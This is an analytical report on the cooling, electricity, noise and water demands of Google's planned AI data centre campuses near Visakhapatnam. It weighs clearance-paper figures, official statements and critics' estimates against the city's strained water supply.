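The average penalty of 35 MW comes to about 300 million kilowatt-hours a year. At the 2.5 GW in the clearance papers, the penalty would average nearly 90 MW and reach 155 to 315 MW on a hot afternoon. These figures leave out fans and pumps. Air-cooled chillers need more fan power, but water-cooled ones also use power to pump water to the cooling towers and run the fans there.

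Published estimates for summer peaks support the middle row, in which evaporation cuts the compressors' electricity use by 29 per cent. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* estimates that evaporation usually cuts peak cooling power in summer by 25 to 35 per cent. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) estimates a cut of 10 to 35 per cent, based on industry disclosures.

The extra electricity that air cooling needs depends heavily on the coolant temperature, and it does not always fall as the coolant gets warmer. With coolant at 33°C, towers could cool the computers without chillers for almost the whole year. Dry coolers could do so only while the outdoor air was below about 28°C, which in Visakhapatnam is roughly half the time. On a 34°C afternoon, the air-cooled site might need 120 MW for compressors, while a site with towers would need none. Averaged over the year, the difference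 would be about 45 MW. Both figures are on the high side because dry coolers could remove some of the heat before the chillers took over.

At 45°C the penalty nearly disappears, since the chillers would seldom run. But hotter chips leak more current, so warm coolant can increase the computers' own electricity use. Zhang and colleagues combined this effect with the cooling load, using measurements from graphics processors training a model. For a site with evaporative cooling in Hong Kong, which is also warm and humid, total electricity use was lowest with coolant at 31°C. In San Francisco, which is cooler, the best temperature was 21°C.

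PUE does not show this extra electricity use because it counts the leaked current as computing. If warmer coolant made 1 GW of computers draw 2 per cent more, the site would need another 20 MW, yet its PUE would improve slightly. A low PUE at the Visakhapatnam campuses would therefore not prove that air cooling used no extra electricity.

The grid connection, transformers and backup generators have to be large enough for the hottest afternoon, even if the site needs their full capacity for only a few dozen hours a year.

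### What models and field trials have found

In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, dry cooling was more efficient than evaporative cooling, as measured by PUE, in about three-quarters of the 589 combinations of climate and coolant temperature. Its median PUE was slightly lower, at 1.075 compared with 1.083 for evaporative cooling.

This happens because the power a fan needs rises with the cube of its speed. When the coolant is much warmer than the air, a dry cooler's fans can turn slowly and use very little electricity. The evaporative system in the model runs its spray pumps all the time. An operator could switch them off in cool weather, so the result partly reflects how the researchers chose to run the system.

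The highest PUE was 1.191 for dry cooling and 1.182 for evaporative cooling, a difference of only 9 MW for 1 GW of computers. This suggests that the 35 MW in the worked example is not too optimistic, but the evidence is weak because the two maxima may come from different climates.

*Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) reports a much larger penalty in a model of the state of Michigan. It simulates a year of operation at a hypothetical data centre near Detroit, with 200 MW of computers, under each of three kinds of cooling. The site used 3.08 billion kilowatt-hours with water-cooled chillers and 4.06 billion with air-cooled chillers, 32 per cent more. For 1 GW of computers, that would be an average of about 560 MW of extra demand.

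That is a poor estimate for Visakhapatnam, because the Michigan researchers deliberately used the least efficient values for mid-size data centres. Their results imply a PUE of about 1.76 with water-cooled chillers and 2.32 with air-cooled ones. A new AI campus would be far more efficient. The study is more useful as a worst case and for what it shows about water at power stations.

The third kind of cooling in the Michigan model used the least electricity, 2.76 billion kilowatt-hours. It blew outdoor air through the halls on days that averaged no more than 27°C and 70 per cent relative humidity, and ran water-cooled chillers the rest of the time. Even in Michigan, humidity limited the use of outdoor air to a quarter of the year. Visakhapatnam's average temperature and humidity both exceed those limits, so outdoor air would seldom be usable there.

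There is less evidence from working sites. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* summarises three cases from the United States. Measurements in hot, dry Phoenix showed the usual trade-off, as water-cooled chillers used less energy but more water than air-cooled ones. In California, a switch to dry cooling saved 12.9 million litres of water a month and raised total costs by only 0.7 per cent. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory added a compressor-free dry cooler and ran the resulting hybrid system for 24 months. On-site water use fell from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kilowatt-hour, with no loss of energy efficiency.

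None of these sites has the climate of Visakhapatnam. Evaporative cooling works best in dry air like that of Phoenix, so a trade-off measured there is probably larger than it would be on the Indian coast. Cool hours made savings easier to achieve in the laboratory's trial, and Visakhapatnam has few of them.

Operators can also divide the load between cooling systems. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes a large data centre that uses dry coolers for its liquid-cooled AI servers and adds evaporative assistance only for the others. If the Visakhapatnam campuses released half their heat through dry coolers and half through air-cooled chillers at 20°C, the average penalty in the worked example would fall to about 17 MW.

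### Water used at power stations

Many power stations also evaporate water, so air cooling could move water use from the data centre to the power stations that supply it. Whether this cancels the water saving depends on how much extra electricity the site needs and how that electricity is generated.

Alston and colleagues use US values that convert to about 2.6 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for a typical coal-fired steam plant, 0.1 for solar panels and zero for wind. They also count hydropower as zero, because about the same amount of water evaporates from a reservoir whether or not the turbines are running. Andhra Pradesh uses all four sources, and the plants that respond to extra demand change from hour to hour. A grid that ran entirely on coal would be the worst case, so the test doesn't require the exact mix.

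The table compares that case with solar power, for 1 GW of computers. The water saved on site would be about 40 million litres a day.

| Extra electricity for air cooling | Water if all from coal (million litres a day) | Water if all from solar (million litres a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 MW (average in the worked example) | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 126 MW (a 42°C afternoon lasting all year) | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| 560 MW (scaled up from the Michigan model) | 35 | 1.3 |

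Even the most extreme of these cases would not cancel the water saving. Air cooling would have to add about 640 MW for every gigawatt of computers before coal plants consumed as much water generating that extra power as the cooling towers would have. Indian plants may use more water than American ones, but even at 3.5 litres per kilowatt-hour the break-even point would be about 480 MW. Air cooling would probably add less than a tenth of that.

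In the Michigan model, too, replacing water-cooled chillers with air-cooled ones raised water consumption at power stations by 32 per cent, from 4.5 to 5.9 million cubic metres a year, but cut on-site consumption from 6.5 to 0.2 million. Total consumption fell by 44 per cent.

The location of the water use also changed. Power stations accounted for 41 per cent of the total with water-cooled chillers and 97 per cent with air-cooled ones, and they drew on river basins across the state. Any extra consumption for the Visakhapatnam data centres might therefore occur far from the city, perhaps in another dry district. Extra generation at Simhadri, the nearest large coal plant, would evaporate little fresh water because the plant cools with seawater.

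How the hub gets the rest of its electricity affects a much larger amount of water. A site with 1 GW of computers and a PUE of 1.2 uses 28.8 million kilowatt-hours a day. If all of it came from coal plants that cool with fresh water, they would consume about 75 million litres a day, nearly twice what air cooling saves on site. Solar power would consume under 3 million litres. The source of the electricity could therefore matter more for India's fresh water than the cooling method, although the cooling method matters more for Visakhapatnam itself.

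### What Google has promised on clean energy

Google has responded to concerns about electricity by saying it will pay for new supply. In the AFP interview that The New Indian Express published, Alexander Smith said Google was "planning to invest in new clean energy projects" in Visakhapatnam, beyond what regulations require, and would pay the full cost of the power infrastructure upgrades it needs. He said that if operating a data centre would take power away from a community, Google would either develop more power or not build there.

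This is a statement of intent, and Smith did not name a solar or wind farm, a capacity or a date. Other sources report larger promises second-hand. People's Democracy (2026), the weekly paper of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), reported an expectation that renewable energy would supply possibly 80 per cent of the project's power. It also reported claims from Adani and related sources that the share would be 100 per cent, with local storage. According to the same article, state ministers have said that $2 billion of a $6 billion Google investment would go to renewable sources and related infrastructure, including a dedicated grid.

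If solar supplied 80 rather than 100 per cent of the electricity in the example above, and freshwater coal plants supplied the rest, generation would consume about 17 million litres of water a day, almost all of it for coal. People's Democracy also notes that the project might need fossil fuels for extra cooling during heat waves, when air cooling needs the most extra electricity.

A percentage for the year can also hide the hours without sun. The computers would run day and night at roughly constant power. If solar farms average a quarter of their rated output, a hub drawing 1.2 GW would need about 4.8 GW of panels to match its annual use, plus enough storage to last through the night. Without storage, other plants would supply the hub after dark, even if Google's purchases matched its use over the year. At the same ratio, the extra 35 MW for air cooling would need about 140 MW of panels.

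One relevant contract covers transmission, not generation. IANS's *Adani Energy Solutions wins Rs 8,500 crore transmission project* (2026) reports that an Adani company won it in July 2026 through competitive bidding. The lines will mainly serve planned green hydrogen and ammonia plants with an estimated demand of 4,500 MW. The company said they would also support the growing load from data centres around Visakhapatnam.

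The contract allows 30 months, so the lines are due around January 2029, about six months after the hub's target opening date of July 2028. The first phase may not need them, since the campuses will grow in steps. But the project can't count as clean supply for the opening, and once built, the lines can carry power from coal plants as well as solar farms.

### Fan noise

Air cooling takes about 90,000 cubic metres of air per second to remove 1 GW of heat, if the air warms by 10°C. A cooling tower might need a third as much, because each cubic metre also carries heat away as water vapour. Towers make noise too, from their fans and falling water, and under the draft BIS code, designers are to consider the towers' noise and vibration, "particularly during silent hours". But an air-cooled site has more fans, and air-cooled chillers add the hum of outdoor compressors.

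The 512 MW campus beside the reservoir would need nearly 50,000 cubic metres of air per second at full size. If each fan moved 10 cubic metres per second, that would take about 5,000 fans. Every tenfold increase in the number of equally loud fans raises the sound level by 10 decibels, so 5,000 fans would be about 37 decibels louder than one. Each doubling of the distance lowers the level by about 6 decibels, so 5,000 fans heard from 700 metres away would be about as loud as one fan at 10 metres.

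This rough estimate treats all the fans as being in one place and ignores barriers, hills and the sound that air and soft ground absorb. It shows why the type of fan matters even at the Kambalakonda sanctuary, 860 metres from the site.

Running more fans at lower speed is the most effective way to reduce the noise. By a common engineering rule, halving a fan's speed lowers its noise by about 15 decibels. It also halves the airflow, so the site needs twice as many fans, which adds back 3 decibels. Overall, fan noise falls by about 12 decibels, and the fans use about a quarter of the electricity because fan power rises with the cube of speed. However, the additional coolers cost money and take up space, and the benefit shrinks in hot weather, when the fans have to speed up.

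In a statement carried by Hindustan Times' *Protests in Visakhapatnam, Thane against mega data centres over water, public resources* (2026), Smith said that Google would address noise by investing in "sound-dampening fans in buildings", along with setbacks from the property line and landscaping buffers. The statement lists noise barriers only among the safeguards for construction. It gives no decibel limit or setback distance, and does not commit Google to barriers around the finished cooling plant.

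It is not entirely clear which fans Google means by "in buildings". Neighbours would mainly hear the outdoor fans on the dry coolers and chillers. A landscaping buffer can hide that equipment, but a thin row of trees blocks little sound. A solid wall works better if it blocks the line of sight to the fans without restricting their air supply.

According to the Reuters report in Oman Observer, a public interest case in the Andhra Pradesh High Court raises the effects of heavy construction and noise on the sanctuary. The state replied that the site was farther from the sanctuary than the law requires, but that does not establish how loud the campus would be. Noise limits meant for people may also be a poor guide for wildlife, because a constant hum can mask bird and frog calls at levels people find tolerable.

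The backup generators are another source of noise. Microsoft's *Noise fact sheet*, which covers the company's own data centres, describes server noise as insignificant. It says Microsoft encloses its generators and adds sound insulation to meet local noise limits, and that generator noise is also insignificant because neighbours are typically hundreds of metres away. This is a company's description of its usual practice, so it doesn't show what people would hear at Visakhapatnam, where the papers list about 1,250 MW of diesel generators. Those generators would normally run only for tests and power cuts, whereas the cooling fans would run every night.

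### Warm exhaust air

A dry cooling system releases all of a data centre's heat as warm air, whereas a cooling tower releases most of it as water vapour, which warms the air near the ground very little. Residents near Amazon's planned data centre in Thane, outside Mumbai, have objected to both this heat and the noise, according to Hindustan Times.

The sites would release a large amount of heat for their area. If the campus beside the reservoir drew 512 MW, it would release about 760 watts per square metre of its 166 acres. Strong midday sunshine delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, but the campus would release heat at night too. At the announced total of 1 GW, the three sites would average about 420 watts per square metre.

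How much this heat would warm the surroundings depends on the wind and on how high the exhaust rises. If a light wind of 3 metres per second crossed the 512 MW campus and the heat mixed evenly into the lowest 100 metres of air, the air leaving the site would be a little under 2°C warmer than the air arriving. Mixing through 200 metres would halve this warming, which would also fade downwind. Hot exhaust tends to rise, which keeps some of the heat away from people on the ground. On a still night the warm air would disperse more slowly, and the hills around the site could slow it further.

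The same exhaust can make the cooling plant less efficient. When coolers stand close together, some of the warm air re-enters their intakes, so they work as if the weather were hotter. In the worked example, a 1 GW site would need about 7 MW more power for cooling for each extra degree at the intakes. Wider spacing and taller outlets reduce this recirculation, but wider spacing uses land that could otherwise separate the fans from the neighbours.

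## The water the sites would still use

Even with no water for cooling, the three campuses would need about 692 cubic metres of fresh water a day for toilets, kitchens, gardens and other uses, according to the site companies' environmental clearance filings. That is less than 2 per cent of what cooling towers would need for 1 GW of computers. It would fill about 100 Olympic pools a year, though many readers of PTI's report will have thought it would fill only one.

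### The figures in the clearance papers

| Site | Fresh water (KLD) | Recycled water (KLD) | Total (KLD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada and Rambilli | 446 | 55 | 501 |
| Adavivaram-Mudasarlova | 246 | 61 | 307 |
| Total | 692 | 116 | 808 |

The first row comes from The News Minute, which gave only a combined figure for the two sites. The second comes from the Human Rights Forum's May 2026 letter, which quotes the developer's environmental management plan.

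These figures seem to conflict with Mongabay India's finding that the Tarluvada clearance gives no figure for operating water use. Gutta Rohith, an advocate with the Human Rights Forum, told its reporter that the clearance did not name a water source either. The News Minute, however, names the state's rural water supply department as the source.

The two outlets most likely used different documents. A clearance is a short order, supported by the developer's application, its management plan and the appraisal committee's minutes. Human Rights Forum's *Suspend Environmental Clearances to Hyperscale Data Parks*, a statement of 27 April, draws on all of these except the application. The daily totals could come from the supporting papers and be missing from the Tarluvada order. If so, they record what the developer expected to use, which is weaker than a limit set by the authority. Sarma's letters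 give reference numbers for both April orders, so anyone with access to the state's records could check.

### How long an Olympic pool would last

At 692 cubic metres a day, the three sites would use an Olympic pool's volume of fresh water in

2,500 ÷ 692 ≈ 3.6 days

The sites would use about 253,000 cubic metres of water a year, or 101 pools. The statement in Business Standard that they would consume less than a pool is true only for a period of three days or less. No published source gives the period the statement covers.

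If PTI's source meant a year, all three sites together would have less than 7 cubic metres a day, which is too little for the staff alone. According to the Human Rights Forum's April statement, official figures put permanent jobs at 575 in Tarluvada and 650 in Rambilli. Indian engineers commonly plan for about 45 litres a day for each office worker, including flushing, so these 1,225 people would need about 55 cubic metres a day. That comes to eight pools a year, not counting the third site or any water for plants.

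The companies may have scaled back their plans since the spring. If the clearance totals are for 2.5 GW and the hub stops at 1 GW, the need for fresh water might fall proportionally, to about 275 cubic metres a day, or 40 pools a year. A pool would then last nine days, so the statement would be true if it referred to a week's use.

The pool figure is still most naturally read as daily use, because the clearance papers count water by the day. But the daily need is only 28 per cent of a pool, and a company proud of its low water use would have good reason to give the lower amount. The pool figure could be a rounded maximum for hot weather, when gardens need more water, or someone may have dropped the words "per day" between the project details and the news report.

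### Gardens, kitchens and the missing fifth

PTI's sources said 80 per cent of the water would go to landscaping, kitchens and workers' facilities. If that share applies to the total in the clearance, it comes to about 554 cubic metres a day, and the remaining 138 have no stated use.

The wastewater figures help show how much of the larger part would be used indoors. Tarluvada and Rambilli would together produce about 172 KLD of wastewater, according to The News Minute. Roughly four-fifths of water used indoors usually ends up as sewage, so indoor use would be about 210 KLD. At 45 litres per person per day, that would serve some 4,700 people, nearly four times the permanent staff. The developer may have allowed for guards, cleaners and contractors, or may have requested a generous amount.

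The other 290 KLD or so at these two sites would not become sewage and is most likely for gardens. Planted areas need about 5 litres per square metre a day in hot weather, so 290 KLD would irrigate about 6 hectares, or some 3 per cent of the land. A campus could easily have that much planting. If so, more than half of the water at these sites might go to plants, and choosing drought-tolerant species could save more water than any change to the toilets.

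The unspecified fifth of the water could be used to humidify the air in some halls, top up the sealed cooling loops when they leak, wash dust and sea salt off the outdoor coils, or fill fire tanks. But according to the Human Rights Forum's letter, the plan for the campus beside the reservoir lists only domestic use, flushing and gardening. Those uses would then account for all of the campus's water, not 80 per cent. Either PTI's sources were describing a later design or the plan left something out.

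The missing fifth is very unlikely to supply regular spraying on hot days. At 1 GW, a fully evaporative system would use up the day's 138 cubic metres in about five minutes. A site that saved this water all year could run such a system for about 30 hours, which is close to the number of hours in which Visakhapatnam exceeds its design temperature. But it would need tanks holding as much as 20 Olympic pools, and no source mentions any. Sprays that only assist dry coolers use less water, so the daily totals don't quite rule out a few hours of spraying.

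The totals also leave out the water needed to fill the cooling loops for the first time. The earlier estimate for 1 GW was 5 to 15 million litres, about as much fresh water as the three sites would use in one to three weeks. The companies would fill the loops once for each phase and need more water whenever they drained a loop for repairs.

### What "zero discharge" covers

PTI's sources promised an on-site treatment plant and "zero discharge" of domestic wastewater, meaning the water from toilets, sinks and kitchens. A typical plant screens out solids, then blows air through tanks where bacteria digest the organic matter. Settling tanks or membranes remove the resulting sludge, and the plant filters and disinfects the remaining water. Some of that water flushes toilets and returns to the plant as sewage. The rest goes onto the gardens, where it evaporates or soaks into the ground.

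Reuse lowers the amount of fresh water a site has to take in, but a site with zero discharge still consumes water, because almost none of the water used on the gardens returns to the source. Zero discharge does keep all sewage, treated or untreated, out of the reservoir.

The published figures leave 117 KLD of treated water unaccounted for. Tarluvada and Rambilli would treat 172 KLD for flushing and gardening, but recycled water makes up only 55 KLD of their stated 501 KLD requirement. The rest may go to gardens that the 501 KLD doesn't cover. In that case, some of the 290 KLD that doesn't become sewage has another purpose, which is missing from the published figures. Alternatively, the total may cover all the gardens, in which case the developer has asked for more fresh water than it needs. Using all the treated water in place of fresh would cut the fresh requirement at the two sites from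 446 KLD to about 330 KLD.

Zero discharge is harder to achieve in the rainy season, from June to November, when the gardens need little irrigation but the toilets still produce wastewater. If 117 KLD of treated water normally went to the gardens, a week of heavy rain would leave about 820 cubic metres unused. To keep a promise of zero discharge, the sites would need tanks or ponds large enough to hold that water.

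The promise is also limited to domestic wastewater, so it does not apply to storm water running off roofs, roads and bare slopes. It does not mention liquid drained from the cooling loops during maintenance, which can contain glycol and chemicals that prevent corrosion. An air-cooled site does not produce salty blowdown from cooling towers, which would otherwise be its largest stream of wastewater.

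Some of the wastewater may also be treated off site. The News Minute reports that it could go to sewage treatment plants or to common effluent treatment plants, which are shared plants that usually serve a group of factories. Water sent to a shared plant might not come back to the campus. PTI's later report mentions only an on-site plant, so the developer may have settled the question since April.

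### Water for construction

All of these figures are for finished campuses. Builders also need water to mix and cure concrete and to control dust, and neither the companies nor the published accounts of the clearance papers give a volume for it.

A rough estimate suggests that the water used in construction is not trivial. The three sites have about 420,000 square metres of planned floor area. If each square metre took half a cubic metre of concrete, and each cubic metre of concrete took 180 litres of water, mixing alone would use about 38,000 cubic metres, or 15 Olympic pools. Wetting a tenth of the land with 2 litres per square metre to control dust would take another 480 cubic metres a day. During dry months of earthmoving, the sites could therefore use water almost as fast as they are planned to when operating. Treated sewage from the city would be suitable for controlling dust, but no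 source says whether the builders use it.

### Are the totals too low?

In its May letter, the Human Rights Forum dismissed 307 KLD as far too little for a 512 MW site. That is true of a site with cooling towers, which would need about 20,000 KLD at full load, almost 70 times the requested amount. Other public estimates for the region are also far higher than the figures in the clearance papers.

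| Estimate | Basis | Water for each gigawatt (MLD) | Three sites at 2.5 GW (MLD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance papers | Fresh water requested for 2.5 GW | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Stop Dirty Data Centers | 1 litre per kilowatt-hour | 24 | 60 |
| State IT minister | 3 TMC a year for 6.5 GW | 36 | 90 |
| Cooling towers, calculated earlier | Evaporation and blowdown | 40 | 100 |

Stop Dirty Data Centers estimates that the 8 GW of data centres planned around the city would use 200 million litres a day (MLD), about half of the city's daily supply. Sarma asked in a Free Press Journal headline how Andhra could provide "millions of gallons a day". Two million US gallons a day would be 7.6 MLD, 11 times the fresh water figure in the clearance papers.

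The minister's figure is more surprising because the state government supports the project. Telangana Today's *Andhra govt allays fears over data centres affecting water supply to Vizag* (2026) reports that Nara Lokesh, the state's IT minister, told the assembly on 19 August that 6.5 GW of data centres would need around 3 TMC of water a year "based on current technology". That is 36 MLD per gigawatt, the amount a cooling tower evaporates to remove a gigawatt of heat. Google had told Reuters about two weeks earlier that its hub would use air cooling, but Lokesh added only that newer technologies should reduce the water needed.

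This doesn't show that the Google sites will have cooling towers. If they account for 1 GW of the 6.5 GW, the other 5.5 GW could use all 3 TMC at about 42 MLD per gigawatt, a plausible rate for evaporative cooling. If they account for 2.5 GW, the other 4 GW would have to use 58 MLD per gigawatt, which is too much, so Lokesh would have had to count Google's sites as water-cooled too. His estimate was probably a rule of thumb that ignored differences between developers.

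Lokesh also said that a 1 GW thermal power plant consumes nearly ten times as much water in a year as a data centre. That is hard to reconcile with his own estimate of 3 TMC, which works out to 36 MLD per gigawatt of data centres. At 2.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW coal plant running at full load consumes about 62 MLD, less than twice as much. If the data centres were air-cooled, the coal plant would consume more than 200 times as much water as they do per gigawatt.

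The obvious reply to the Human Rights Forum is that an air-cooled campus has no cooling water to declare, and the differences between sites fit this. Water used for cooling should rise with electrical capacity, but the campus beside the reservoir has 20 per cent of the combined capacity and 36 per cent of the fresh water. Its share of the floor area, 29 per cent, is closer to its share of the water, as would be expected if the water were for people and gardens, whose use rises roughly with the size of a site. This is only weak evidence because there are just two figures to compare.

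The reply leaves much unproved. The low totals alone can't confirm air cooling, because a plan that omitted its cooling water by mistake would have the same totals. The group's April statement also gives reason for caution. It describes the Tarluvada and Rambilli filings as identical and based on a template, and a consultant filling in a standard form for an office park would list toilets and gardens whatever the cooling system.

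The water plans may also have changed since the spring. The Human Rights Forum and The News Minute both report that the water would come from a rural supply scheme. But by August the state was telling Reuters that the data centres would use no water meant for rural or residential purposes, according to AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026). If the reported water source is out of date, the reported quantities could be too.

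The type of outdoor cooler, a water balance for the hottest day and the size of the supply pipe would settle most of the uncertainty about water use. The pipe size would be especially informative, because a connection for 307 kilolitres a day is far too small to feed cooling towers at 512 MW, and a much larger one would need explaining.

The state authority cleared the campus on 10 June, three weeks after the letter. Human Rights Forum's *Rescind Environmental Clearance for Vizag Hyperscale Data Center at Adavivaram-Mudasarlova* complains that the authority did so despite "sustained and well-founded objections". The dispute has since reached the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court. Thyagarajan (2026), in *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance*, reports that Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councillor, has appealed against the clearance, alleging among other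 things that the appraisal did not adequately consider how much water the campus needs.

### Google's pledge to replenish water

For the fresh water the sites consume, Google points to its company-wide pledge that by 2030 it will replenish 120 per cent of what it uses. Alexander Smith repeated the pledge in The New Indian Express.

Companies usually replenish water by paying for projects that save it or add it to a river or aquifer, such as repairing leaking pipes, restoring a wetland or helping farmers to irrigate more efficiently. They rarely put water back where a data centre took it. A company estimates how much extra water each project makes available per year and counts that volume against its own consumption. The result depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the project, and on how much of the credit the company takes when others share the cost.

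For the three sites, 120 per cent of the fresh water in the clearance papers would be about 830 cubic metres a day, or 300 million litres a year. A modest leak-repair programme in a large city could save that much.

But Google could meet the target through projects on other continents, without adding any water to the local watershed, which its own assessment found to be under pressure. Its data centres consumed about 31 billion litres in 2024, according to Mongabay India, and the three sites would add less than 1 per cent to that total. The watershed plan Google promised at the groundbreaking would be more useful to the city, provided it sets a volume.

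Air cooling makes the pledge much easier for Google to meet, though the pledge itself matters relatively little to Visakhapatnam. With cooling towers, a 1 GW hub at full load would need about 14.6 billion litres of water a year, nearly half of what all of Google's data centres consumed in 2024. A 2.5 GW hub would need more than all of them together. Google would then have had to find projects to offset most of that water, so it had its own reason to avoid evaporative cooling, apart from any concern for the local watershed.

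The pledge also sets its target for 2030, which does not cover the first two years if the hub opens in 2028, as it should. An annual total can include water that a project stores or saves during the monsoon, but the city needs water most in the dry months before the monsoon.

Two kinds of water may fall outside the count. The first is water used at the sites, because subsidiaries of Adani Infra hold the sites and their permits, and Google may not treat that water as part of its own operations, though Smith's answer implies that it does. The second is water that evaporates at power stations, which is more clearly left out because Google does not consume it on any of its sites. Coal plants might consume 2.2 million litres a day to supply the extra electricity for air cooling at 1 GW, three times the fresh water requested for all three campuses.

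## The city's water supply and the reservoir beside the site

Visakhapatnam receives about 410 million litres of water a day (MLD) but needs 480, according to government figures in the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in August 2026. The three Google campuses would add less than 1 MLD to that need if they use air cooling. Other data centres planned around the city could add far more, and officials and company sources have given conflicting accounts of where the water would come from. Construction could also affect the reservoir beside the Adavivaram-Mudasarlova campus, regardless of how the campus is cooled.

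### Where the city gets its water

The Greater Visakhapatnam Municipal Corporation (GVMC) runs the supply and draws on sources up to 190 kilometres away. The yields in the table come from the Central Ground Water Board (CGWB), a national agency. The water levels are for 23 July and come from *జలాశయాలు వెలవెల* (2026), a report by the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy on the shrinking reservoirs. Each level is the water's height above the minimum, as a percentage of the range from minimum to full.

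| Source | Usual yield (MLD) | Level, July 2025 | Level, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeleru reservoir and Godavari river | 182–204 | 38% | 23% |
| Raiwada reservoir | 72.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Thatipudi reservoir | 45 | 87% | 77% |
| Meghadrigadda reservoir | 41 | 35% | 35% |
| Gosthani river | 20.5 | 48% | 28% |
| Mudasarlova reservoir | 4.5 | 35% | 18% |
| Gambheeram reservoir | 2.7 | 34% | 34% |
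| Other local sources | 11.8 | | |

The percentages overstate how much water the reservoirs hold, because most reservoirs are narrower near the bottom and so hold less water per metre of depth there. The identical readings for Meghadrigadda and Gambheeram in the two years may be a copying error.

Yeleru supplies about half of the total in this table. In Deccan Chronicle, former GVMC commissioner P. Sampath Kumar put its canal's share at 68 per cent. The company that manages the canal also supplies the city's steel plant, the Simhadri power station, a port and an industrial zone, according to The Hindu's *Visakhapatnam Industrial Water Supply Company to repair Yeleru Left Main Canal*. A fault at Yeleru therefore affects both households and heavy industry.

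The monsoon rains largely failed in the summer of 2026. Andhrajyothy's *నీటి ఎద్దడి* (2026) reported on 2 August that gate repairs had stopped the flow from Yeleru for 15 days. Engineers pumped water from Kateru instead, until an electrical problem interrupted the pumping. Some areas had no water for two days, and officials announced that they would stop supplying industry in order to serve the city.

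Other areas received water only once every two or three days, and the price of a 6,000-litre tanker of water in one district rose from 1,500 rupees to 5,000, according to Andhrajyothy's *నీటి టాంకర్ల దోపిడీ* (2026). Andhrajyothy's *విశాఖలో నీటి కొరతపై ముందస్తు చర్యలు* (2026) reports that the current commissioner, Ketan Garg, named six areas with severe shortages, including Arilova, which is close to the Mudasarlova reservoir. GVMC had lengthened Arilova's supply from 30 minutes to 45 and was sending free tankers.

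Groundwater is a poor backup because the region's hard rock stores water mainly in cracks, and wells yield less than a litre per second in three-quarters of the district. The CGWB classed the city's groundwater as "safe" in 2022 because users extracted only 48 per cent of the amount available each year, but many of the city's borewells ran dry in 2026.

Officials disagree somewhat about the size of the shortage. Sampath Kumar gave a supply of 400 MLD and a need of 463 MLD, while the CGWB gives 391 and 490 MLD for 2023. Andhrajyothy puts the city's need at 90 million gallons a day, plus up to 40 million for industry, or 409 MLD and up to 182 MLD if these are imperial gallons. The 409 MLD is close to the government's figure for supply, so it probably describes what GVMC normally delivers rather than what people would use without rationing.

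### How much the campuses would add

The table compares the project's possible water use with the supply of 410 MLD. The last column uses the CGWB's planning figure of 135 litres per person per day.

| Case | Water (MLD) | Share of city supply | Equivalent number of residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh water in the clearance papers, three sites | 0.69 | 0.2% | 5,100 |
| Evaporative cooling at 1 GW, evaporation only | 36 | 9% | 267,000 |
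| The same, with blowdown | 40 | 10% | 296,000 |
| Evaporative cooling at 2.5 GW, with blowdown | 100 | 24% | 741,000 |

The fresh water planned for the three data centre sites would add about 1 per cent to the city's shortfall of 70 MLD. Cooling towers for 1 GW would have increased the shortfall by more than half if they drew on the same sources. *Vizag IT Hub Faces Water Stress, Firms Urged to Conserve* (Aruna, 2026) reports that two existing IT campuses in the city use nearly 6.2 MLD, up from about 4.5 MLD three or four years ago. Their current use is nine times the fresh water planned for the three sites.

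Critics had not exaggerated how much water a water-cooled hub would need. In the letter that Free Press Journal covered, Sarma put the need at 2.7 to 4.1 million gallons a day for 1 GW. In US gallons, that is 10 to 16 million litres a day (MLD), less than half of what cooling towers would need at full load.

The city's future demand depends much more on population than on the data centres. The CGWB expects the city to need 828 MLD by 2031. Garg projected a lower figure, 726 MLD by 2040, and listed the Google data centre, an airport, industrial zones and 750,000 new homes among the causes of the increase, according to Water Digest's *GVMC projects Vizag’s water requirement may rise to 726 MLD by 2040*. The fresh water demand stated in the clearance papers would account for only about 0.2 per cent of the increase Garg projected.

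People who move to the city for work could have a larger effect on the water supply. The state expects the project to create up to 188,000 direct and indirect jobs. If newcomers filled all of them, these workers would use about 25 MLD at home, not counting their families. That is an upper limit, because local people would take some of the jobs and the site companies' proposals list only 1,725 permanent ones.

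### Conflicting accounts of the water source

The clearance papers named a rural water supply scheme as the source. But on 1 June 2026, before the third campus had its clearance, the state's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, suggested that the data centres would use water from the Godavari river. According to The News Minute, the city's member of parliament has said this water would come through the Polavaram project, a dam on the Godavari with a canal running towards Visakhapatnam.

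In August the state told Reuters that the data centres would not use the nearby reservoir or water meant for rural or residential purposes. Two weeks later, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Misinformation Being Spread On Vizag Data Centres* (2026), Lokesh told the state assembly that dedicated pipelines would bring the water from Polavaram's industrial allocation. In October, PTI's sources mentioned only that each site would have its own industrial connection.

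The later accounts are compatible, because an industrial connection could carry water from Polavaram. The rural scheme is inconsistent with them, and if the companies have dropped it, the state granted the clearances on the basis of a source that the campuses will not use. The Human Rights Forum argues in its cases before India's environmental court that the state did not properly assess the effect of drawing water from the rural scheme.

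K. S. Viswanathan, the state's director of information, gave The News Minute more detail for *At Vizag people’s convention on AI data centres*, its report on a meeting of opponents on 6 September. He said that Polavaram would start operating in March 2027 and provide about 25 TMC to the city, with 6 TMC set aside for industry, including data centres. He also said that residents would lose nothing because the data centres would receive only new water from Polavaram and desalination.

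If the totals are annual, 25 TMC is about 1,940 MLD, nearly five times the city's present supply, and the industrial share is 465 MLD. The CGWB gives a much smaller allocation of 12 TMC, or about 930 MLD, for homes and industry together. If that water arrived every year, it would more than cover the need the CGWB projects for 2031 but fall short of the 1,078 MLD projected for 2041.

Some Godavari water has already reached the city. The canal opened in September, and Deccan Chronicle's *High-Rise Buildings To Breathe Easy With Godavari Water* reported that the city expected 110 million gallons a day from it this year, or about 500 MLD. But the shortage did not end immediately. A local legislator complained in Deccan Chronicle's *Visakhapatnam* that the drinking water supply had not improved despite the new water.

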